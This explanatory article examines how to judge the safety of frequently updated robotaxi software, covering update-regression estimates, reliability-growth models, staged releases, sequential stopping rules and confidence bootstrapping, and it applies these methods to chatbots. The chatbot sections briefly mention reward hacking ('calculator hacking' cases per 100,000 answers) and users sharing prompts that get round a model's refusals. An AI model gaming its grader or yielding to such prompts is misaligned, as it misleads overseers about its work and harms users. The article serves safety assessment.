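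A robotaxi's record usually spans many updates, and the doubts about each one add up. If each of ten updates has a 1 percent chance of making the car worse, the chance that at least one did could be as high as 10 percent. The assessor can then be only about 90 percent sure that the latest version is no worse than the first. If the chance is 5 percent per update, that confidence could fall to about 50 percent. Miles driven many updates ago should therefore count for less than miles driven on the previous release, even if every update since then looked harmless.

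### Estimating φ from past updates

An assessor can estimate φ by counting how many earlier updates of the same kind that passed the same review later proved worse than the versions they replaced. If a developer has released 40 such updates and two proved worse, the simple estimate of φ is 95 percent. But 40 is a small sample, and the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of bad updates is about 15 percent, so a cautious assessor would use 85 percent.

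The choice of φ has a large effect. With an unlimited old record, reaching 95 percent confidence requires no new miles if φ is 95 percent, but 112 million if φ is 85 percent. By the 3/n rule, a developer needs about 60 updates without a bad one to support a φ of 95 percent, and about 300 to support 99 percent. At one update every 16 days, 300 updates would take 13 years, and the developer's methods would change considerably in that time.

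The updates also have to be similar. A history of 300 small repairs is weak evidence about the effects of retraining the whole driving system. Dividing the updates by type makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer updates in each group.

For rare harms, the estimate is circular. To know that an update raised the death rate, the developer would have to measure the rate for each version, which takes hundreds of millions of miles per version. If the developer had those miles, it wouldn't need φ. Suppose an update doubles the rate from 1 to 2 deaths per 100 million miles, and the developer replaces that version after 10 million miles. The expected number of deaths over that distance rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but most likely nobody dies in either case, and the developer records the update as a success.

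An assessor can at least allow for the bad updates that nobody noticed. If N updates passed review, m later proved worse, and the developer recognises a fraction d of the bad ones, then

φ ≈ 1 − m / (dN)

With two known bad updates out of 40, φ is 95 percent if the developer recognises every bad update, 90 percent if it recognises half of them, and 75 percent if it recognises one in five. For deaths, d is probably very small, and nobody knows its value.

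Developers can judge past updates by more common events, such as injury crashes or hard braking, which gives a usable φ for those events. Applying that φ to deaths assumes that an update that makes deaths more likely also makes those events more frequent. That may be true of an update that makes the car brake later in all conditions. It is less likely to be true of a fault that appears only in an unusual situation, like the one at stopped school buses, which would not have shown up in Waymo's injury figures.

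The alternative is expert judgement. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe formal methods for turning it into probabilities. Analysts have used some of these methods to assess nuclear risks. For example, an interviewer may ask experts how surprised they would be by different outcomes. Salako and Muhammad don't claim that these methods find one correct number. If several values are defensible, they recommend repeating the calculation with each to see whether the conclusion changes. Changing φ will often change the conclusion, as the difference between 85 and 95 percent shows.

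An assessor can sometimes measure part of what φ depends on. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. In the example, difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving. The paper uses this difference to support a φ of 90 percent.

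The example sets the goal at one failure in 10,000 scenarios and the required bound at one in 1,000, with θ at 80 percent. After 200 new scenarios without a failure, the lowest confidence is 84.4 percent with no old record and 89.9 percent with 1,000 old scenarios. Those 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones. The benefit levels off as the old record grows, so this 12 percent rate doesn't carry over to larger records, and 10,000 old scenarios would replace fewer than 1,200 new ones.

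The software in this example stays the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. This difference is important because weather records can show that summer has fewer difficult scenarios, but no comparable statistics show that a retrained network has fewer faults. Even for the seasons, getting from 14 and 9 percent to a φ of 90 percent requires judgement, because the car might handle rain well and low summer sun badly.

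### Extrapolating a trend

If a car has improved with every update for years, a developer may want to assume that the latest version continues the trend. Engineers study such trends with reliability-growth models, which fit a curve to past failures and use it to predict future ones. A common version is the power law

expected failures after m miles = λm^β

where λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. If β is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if β is below 1, failures become rarer. Suppose β is 0.5 and a car has had 100 failures in its first million miles. The model predicts 200 after four million. The rate at that moment falls from 50 per million miles at the one-million mark to 25 at the four-million mark, and the model predicts 12.5 at 16 million.

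In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted models of this kind to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, in which a car or its test driver ends automated driving. They found the models useful for planning future tests, especially when corrected for their past errors. But they object to using them to decide whether a car is safe, because a general improvement doesn't mean every update is an improvement. That decision depends on the prediction for the version just released, and if that version is much worse, the model can't detect it until failures occur.

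Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety. A nervous test driver may take over unnecessarily, and an inattentive one may miss a real danger. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less closely, so the disengagement rate could fall partly because drivers are failing to intervene when they should.

*Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) analyses Waymo's test cars in San Francisco without information on which software they were running. For the disengagements that Waymo attributed to software, it therefore uses cars that started work between December 2020 and November 2021, and assumes that they all had the same version and received any updates at the same time.

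The power law fitted these data badly because the disengagement rate first rose and then fell significantly after about six months, a pattern that a power law can't reproduce. The researchers concluded that they couldn't use the model for forecasts. By contrast, the rate per mile of disengagements caused by the car failing to detect objects correctly increased at high mileage, especially after a car had driven 18,000 miles. A single trend line for all disengagements could have hidden this increase behind the improvement in the software.

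Zhao and colleagues accept one use of growth models in a safety argument. An assessor could use a model's prediction, instead of an engineer's estimate, as the prior belief in conservative Bayesian inference. The model would need a reliable series of dangerous events that excludes unnecessary takeovers and includes missed dangers. Its high-confidence predictions would also need a good record, with those made at 99 percent confidence proving right about 99 percent of the time. They note that researchers have rarely tested the models at such levels.

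### What would have to hold for chatbots

Researchers have developed these calculations for cars and for systems such as nuclear reactor protection. Applying them to a chatbot would first require a reliable count of failures. Salako and Muhammad describe what this involves for a safety monitor in a car, which either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. For every decision, the developer would ideally log the software version, its settings, what the monitor detected and the driving conditions. An analyst then works out what the right decision would have been. A chatbot developer could do something similar for a filter that allows or blocks answers, but someone would have to judge whether each answer was harmful, because unchecked conversations can't be counted as free of failures.

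The log also has to record the type of each failure. A filter, for example, can block a harmless answer or let a harmful one through. Salako and Muhammad find that the type makes no difference while the record is clean but matters a great deal once a failure occurs. In one of their examples, an assessor who knows the type of a single failure needs about 1,000 times as many further clean decisions to regain 95 percent confidence as one who ignores the type. Under weaker prior beliefs, no amount of clean evidence is enough. An assessor who counts all failures together may therefore think the calculation is cautious when it is optimistic.

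People would also have to keep using the chatbot in much the same way, and the outcome of each conversation would have to be nearly independent of the others. Chatbots fit these assumptions badly because people copy prompts that get round a model's refusals. Salako and Muhammad tested what happens if an assessor has some doubt about independence. As the clean record grew, the lowest confidence first rose and then fell towards zero, because a long run without failures may just mean that conditions have stayed easy. A chatbot could have a clean record for months only because nobody had published a prompt that defeats its safeguards yet.

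The assessor also needs evidence for θ and φ. For cars, the evidence for θ can come from a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify, but a chatbot's refusals usually come from the same network as its answers. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 each did worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's safety measures, so an assessor would struggle to justify a φ near 95 percent for those kinds of misbehaviour. If φ were 50 percent, even an unlimited old record would leave confidence in the new model at 50 percent.

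The assessor doesn't need the old record for common chatbot failures, because a developer can measure their rates directly on the new model. Grading a few hundred thousand answers is enough to measure a rate like GPT-5.4's 35 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers. The old record would be most valuable for rare and severe failures, where the evidence for θ and φ is weakest.

These methods work best when the developer leaves the snapshot unchanged and adds a filter that can only block answers. For harmful answers, this change is close to an unconditional improvement, so φ could be very high. But the developer would still need a reliable count of the old version's harmful answers.

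## Release in stages and collect fresh evidence

The new version has to be used to collect evidence that the old record can't supply, but it may be worse than the old one. A staged release limits the possible harm by giving the new version to a small share of vehicles or users first. After a waiting period, the developer checks the failures against a rule it set beforehand, then either widens the release or withdraws the new version.

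Waymo has more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. If it first installed a release on 40 of them, those cars would drive about 38,500 miles a week at the fleet's 2026 pace. At Waymo's reported rate through March 2026, 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, the 40 cars would have an injury crash about once every 37 weeks. Engineers can't learn much from crashes at this stage, so they have to look at events that happen every day, such as hard braking, near misses, traffic violations and requests for remote help.

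### How soon a worse version would show

Waymo's figures through March cover 220.6 million miles and imply about 156 injury crashes, about three of them with serious injuries.

Suppose a new release doubles the crash rate. Over a distance in which the old version would average nine crashes, it would have 15 or more only about 4 percent of the time. The new release would average 18 and have about an 80 percent chance of reaching 15. A developer that withdraws the release at 15 crashes will therefore catch most releases that double the rate and seldom withdraw one that is no worse. The distance required is

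miles = 9 / old crash rate per mile

For injury crashes, this is 12.7 million miles, which the whole fleet drives in a little over three weeks at 3.85 million miles a week. For crashes in which an airbag inflates in any vehicle, it is 30 million miles, or about eight weeks. For serious-injury crashes, it is about 660 million miles, or 3.3 years.

A much worse release can be detected sooner. If the crash rate rises tenfold, two crashes over a distance in which the old version would average 0.3 are enough to justify withdrawing it, with about the same error rates. The table shows how long detection takes when only part of the fleet has the new version.

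| Share of fleet on the new version | Injury crashes up tenfold | Injury crashes doubled | Serious-injury crashes doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 11 weeks | 6 years | 330 years |
| 10 percent | 8 days | 33 weeks | 33 years |
| 50 percent | 1.5 days | 7 weeks | 7 years |
| 100 percent | 18 hours | 3 weeks | 3.3 years |

The last column is only a rough guide, because three crashes are too few to establish the old rate with much precision. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 271.3 million miles through June. Using that total barely changes the injury calculation, but it raises the whole-fleet figure for serious injuries from 3.3 years to about four, because the serious-injury count still appears to be three. Given how much a count of three can vary by chance, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 20 years.

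For injury crashes, a reset is therefore a small burden on the developer, because the new version can drive enough miles within a month to tell whether it is much worse. A reset for serious-injury crashes would require driving one release for years, but developers often replace releases within weeks. The decision for those crashes has to be based mainly on the old record and the evidence about the update.

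Smaller increases take much longer to detect. To detect a 20 percent rise in injury crashes with the same reliability, the fleet would need to drive about 230 million miles, which would take more than a year. A release that passes the three-week test may therefore still be somewhat worse than the one it replaced.

### Choosing a stopping rule

The calculation above assumes that the developer checks the count once, at the end. In practice, it will look every day, and each look gives chance another opportunity to produce a false alarm. A sequential test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows for this. For a doubled rate, the developer keeps a running score:

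score = 0.69 × (crashes observed) − (crashes expected at the old rate)

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of withdrawing a release that is no worse and a 20 percent chance of passing one that doubles the injury crash rate, it withdraws the release when the score reaches 2.77 and expands it when the score falls to −1.56. A release with no injury crashes could expand after 2.2 million miles, and one with three would need 5.1 million. The developer would withdraw a release that had five injury crashes in its first 950,000 miles. On average, this rule needs roughly half the 12.7 million miles that the single check requires.

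Setting the two error rates is a safety decision. A developer that accepts a 20 percent chance of missing a doubled crash rate will let through one such release in five. It could reduce that risk by waiting longer or by withdrawing more good releases. The developer should set the rule before the release begins, because engineers who have seen the crashes can easily find a reason to excuse some of them.

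Some events call for action without any statistics. If a car drives past a stopped school bus while a child is crossing, engineers can find the fault by examining that one event. The rule therefore needs to list the events that halt expansion at once and name someone with the authority to order the halt.

### What a small share limits

Detecting a worse version by counting crashes takes the same number of crashes however small the initial release is. A version that doubles the injury crash rate has to cause about 15 injury crashes before the increase is detectable, whether the whole fleet runs it for three weeks or a tenth of the fleet runs it for most of a year.

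Releasing an update in stages reduces the harm a faulty version can do between the first warning and its withdrawal. Waymo took 12 days to finish installing its school-bus repair in November 2025. A release with ten times the usual injury rate would cause about 47 injury crashes if it stayed on the whole fleet for 12 days after the first warning, and about five if it were on only a tenth of the fleet. Starting with a small share of the fleet also limits the harm from a fault that engineers can recognise after one incident.

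Releasing an update in several steps limits how many people a gross fault can harm at first, and the later steps provide enough miles to detect smaller increases in the crash rate. A developer that stayed at 1 percent of vehicles for months would put few people at risk but would learn almost nothing about crash rates. Everyone else would also be left with any faults that the update repairs.

### Rollbacks and narrower restrictions

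A developer can go back to the old version quickly only if it keeps that version ready to install and checks that the software still works with the current maps, servers and hardware. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o in April 2025. A robotaxi company may take longer because it has to install the software on each car.

Going back to the old version is a poor choice if that version has a serious fault. Removing Waymo's school-bus repair, for example, would have restored the software that drove past stopped buses more often. A company can instead stop using its cars in the conditions where they fail. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how the cars handled construction sites, according to *Data*, a news report on the company's record in Phoenix. Federal crash data showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction,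 so a rule based only on crashes there would not have prompted the pause.

The pause also let the cars keep driving on city streets, where the freeway fault didn't matter. But it didn't permanently fix the problem, and Waymo had to recall its software in November because cars could enter closed freeway lanes. After a restriction or a repair, the developer should therefore return to the affected conditions in stages too, and start a new count for those conditions.

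### Confidence bootstrapping

A stopping rule sets out when the developer must withdraw a release, but a new fleet also needs a limit on how fast it may grow, even if it has had no crashes. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated such a limit. In the process they call "confidence bootstrapping", a little justified confidence in safety permits a little driving. If nothing goes wrong, that driving justifies more confidence, which permits more driving.

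They estimate the chance that the fleet will complete a stated amount of further driving without a mishap, meaning whichever bad event the assessor has chosen, rather than trying to prove that the failure rate is below some very low figure. Before the driving starts, the assessor needs a probability P that the self-driving software has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. The remaining probability, 1 − P, covers faulty software with an unknown failure rate, and the calculation uses whichever rate gives the worst prediction.

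Let s be the chance that the faulty software would have got through the driving so far without a mishap. If the fleet now drives k times as far again, the chance of no mishap is

[P + (1 − P)s^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P)s]

Suppose P is 92 percent and the fleet is about to drive five times its past distance. The risk is highest when s is about 69 percent. At that value, the clean record reduces the chance that the software is faulty from 8 percent to 5.7 percent. Faulty software would have an 84 percent chance of causing a mishap in the next stage, so the overall risk of a mishap is 4.8 percent. An assessor who requires 95 percent confidence can therefore approve a stage five times as long as the distance already driven.

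How long this approval lasts depends on how fast the fleet grows. If the fleet stays the same size, two months without a mishap support another ten. If new vehicles join at a steady rate from the start, the total distance grows with the square of time, so a year without a mishap supports about 17 more months (√6 − 1 years).

A developer can control the risk by expanding its fleet more slowly, as Bishop and colleagues show with an example of vehicles on a closed site such as a factory or mine. Five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, and those 120 vehicle-months support another 600. The same five vehicles would take ten years to use the 600, but if ten vehicles join every month, the fleet will use them up in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year, then ten, keeps the approved period from falling below 15.4 months.

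For public roads, the researchers assume much less initial confidence. In their example, an assessor is 80 percent sure that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10 percent risk of an accident in the next stage. That stage can then cover three times the distance already driven. One car drives for a month, three drive the next month, and nine the month after. If there are no accidents, those 13 vehicle-months support another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars. Because the assessor is 80 percent sure that the car is that safe, the total risk doesn't keep growing with each stage, and the chance of an accident across all these stages is at most slightly more than 20 percent.

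If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, the approximation behind this example holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months, or 1 million kilometres (620,000 miles). Waymo's fleet drives that far in little more than a day, so the example suits a small test fleet much better than an established service.

The method also assumes that mishaps are independent and equally likely on every trip, and that the trips so far resemble later ones. But a single test car can't sample all the places a large fleet will drive. It is also hard to defend the claim that a car controlled by machine learning has no dangerous faults, so the researchers use a very low accident rate instead of zero for road vehicles. They expect a claim of no dangerous faults to be plausible mainly for simple safety monitors on closed sites.

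The calculation no longer applies after a single mishap, because the mishap disproves the claim that the software never fails. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car meant to have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if its cars are acceptably safe, and the method doesn't cover that stage.

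### What another update does to the process

The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, so for frequently updated cars it applies only between one update and the next. If the developer convincingly shows that an update didn't make the car less safe, it can keep counting the earlier driving. Bishop and colleagues had not yet worked out how to combine their method with the calculations for an update that is only probably no less safe.

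Without such evidence, an update resets the past distance to zero, so the approved distance, which is a multiple of it, also becomes zero. With a P of 92 percent, the formula doesn't support even a first mile at 95 percent confidence, so the developer has to accept a higher risk to start a new pilot. If φ, the probability that the update did no harm, is only 90 percent, even an unlimited record from the old version can't raise confidence in the new one to 95 percent before the new one has driven.

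A developer that updates its cars every 16 days could end up restarting the pilot each time. It could avoid this by releasing large changes less often and sending out small repairs separately, with evidence that each repair affects nothing else. The expansion could then continue while repairs are released. This would delay some improvements, but each major version would have time to build a useful record.

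### Millions of conversations in a day

Chatbot developers can collect fresh evidence much faster. Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users who average five conversations a week. If 1 percent of them get a new model, they will have about seven million conversations a day. If a failure used to occur once in 100,000 conversations, the developer could detect a doubling of that rate in about three hours, provided it recognised every failure. If a failure used to occur once in ten million conversations, detecting a doubling would take about 13 days with the same 1 percent of users.

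These times assume that the developer finds every failure. If users report only one failure in a thousand and the developer has no other way to find them, the three hours become more than four months. Automated graders can check far more conversations than users report, but they can miss a wrong drug dose if they lack information about the correct one.

Some harms appear only after a short waiting period has ended. A chatbot that encourages someone to stop taking a medicine, or gradually makes a lonely person more dependent on it, may not cause visible harm for weeks. To detect such harm, the developer has to keep each person on the same model across conversations, with a comparison group on the old model for weeks or months. Even then, the developer may never learn what happened to a person who stopped using the chatbot.

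The early stages of a release also reveal little about deliberate misuse. A random 1 percent of users includes only about 1 percent of the people skilled at getting round a model's refusals, and they may need time to find its weaknesses. The early failure rate mostly reflects tricks that worked on the old model. Because new tricks spread quickly once published, a first week without failures is weak evidence about the second. The developer can invite skilled testers to attack the model during the first stage, but it has to keep watching for new tricks after the release reaches everyone.

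### Mixed fleets and changing routes

During a staged release, the developer has two versions in use at once. It can compare them fairly if it assigns cars or users to each version at random and both versions run during the same weeks, in the same weather and streets or on the same requests.

A company that releases a new version in one city first can misjudge its safety, because crash rates differ between cities. Through March 2026, Waymo had 0.57 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 0.91 in Los Angeles and 0.71 across all five cities. If it released a new version only in Phoenix, and that version raised the crash rate there by a quarter, the rate would be 0.71, the same as the fleet's average. If it later moved a version that had no effect on crash risk from Phoenix to Los Angeles, that version's crash rate would rise by 60 percent. Waymo would therefore have to compare the new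 version with the old one in the same city.

Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. A cautious developer might run a new version in empty cars first. Those miles would show how the car behaves around other road users, but they would not test pickups or drop-offs. An empty car also has no passengers to injure, so the injury rate could rise once people got in, even if the car drove exactly as before.

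User groups can change in the same way, as Tesla's did when it released beyond its early-access programme. If a chatbot developer starts with paying customers, it may get many questions about work and relatively few from children or people in distress. The results will support expanding to similar customers more strongly than expanding to everyone.

### Popov's models for changing conditions

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) proposes keeping a separate record for each kind of driving condition. As in the earlier calculation for regression tests, the overall failure rate is the sum of each condition's failure rate multiplied by its share of the driving. Popov treats both the rates and the shares as uncertain and updates them separately as the cars drive.

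In an invented example, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident. They drive a quarter of those miles in the most dangerous condition, where the assessor had expected a tenth. The table gives the expected share of driving and accident rate for each condition, and the last row gives the resulting average.

| Condition | Share before | Share after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Accidents per 1,000 miles, after |
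|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| All driving | | | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The expected accident rate falls in every condition, but the expected overall rate rises because the cars now seem likely to spend more time in condition 1. The assessor's probability that the overall rate is below 2 accidents per 1,000 miles falls from 41 to 36 percent. A calculation that pools the 500 miles raises the probability to 56 percent.

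This result depends on treating the 500 miles as a sample of future driving. If the developer deliberately sent its test cars to difficult streets, the assessor should keep the original shares and update only the accident rates. The overall rate then falls from 2.3 to about 2.0. The example also gives the original shares only as much weight as 100 observed miles. It shows why an assessor needs to know where the cars drove and who chose the routes, not that clean driving is generally bad news.

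Popov also argues that conservative Bayesian inference can be too optimistic because it ignores changing conditions. The criticism is fair if an assessor uses the method's result after the mix of driving has changed, but the method is guaranteed to be conservative only when past and future driving are alike. Popov's model makes the doubtful assumption that learning about one condition reveals nothing about the others. A brake fault, for example, could cause accidents in all five conditions.

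In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025), the developer estimates an individual car's risk by combining the fleet's accident rate in each driving condition with the share of miles the car drives in that condition. One of the five cars in the example drives 45 of its 100 miles in the most dangerous condition, so its risk is higher than the fleet average. The developer could warn or restrict that car without recalling the others.

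A staged release could use the same calculation. The first stage would provide a failure rate for each condition, and the developer would apply those rates to the mix of conditions it expected in the next city. Chatbot developers could do this with subjects, languages or types of user. The calculation can't provide a rate for a condition that was absent from the first stage, such as snow for a fleet that has driven only in Phoenix. Popov looked for real data to test the method, but the US, British and German crash databases he examined weren't detailed enough.

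### What to publish for each version

David Harkey, president of the IIHS, has said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars continuously, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). In the same report, Koopman warns that combined safety figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual incidents. Outsiders could check a staged release if the developer published the following for each version:

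| | Robotaxis | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | First use, each expansion, any pause and final withdrawal, with the share of the fleet at each step | The same dates for each snapshot, set of standing instructions and filter, with the share of users |
| Exposure | Miles and rides by week and city, with empty miles listed separately | Conversations and users by week, with the number that someone or something checked for failures |
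| Events | Crashes by severity, traffic violations, and errors by remote staff | Failures by type and severity, with an estimate of how many the checks miss |
| Conditions | Type of road, weather, time of day, and encounters with hazards such as stopped school buses | Subject, language, type of user and available tools |
| Release rule | The limits for expansion and withdrawal, set before the release, and any exceptions made | The same |

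The fourth row includes encounters with hazards so that readers can calculate violations per encounter for each release.

Figures for a single release can look alarming by chance, for example if one serious crash happens in its first five million miles. To account for this, developers can publish the range of rates consistent with the count and let readers combine releases that differ only in small repairs. Chatbot developers also have to protect private conversations, but they can publish counts by week and subject without revealing what anyone wrote. After a successful attack, they could publish the date and type of failure at once and withhold the details until they have fixed the weakness.
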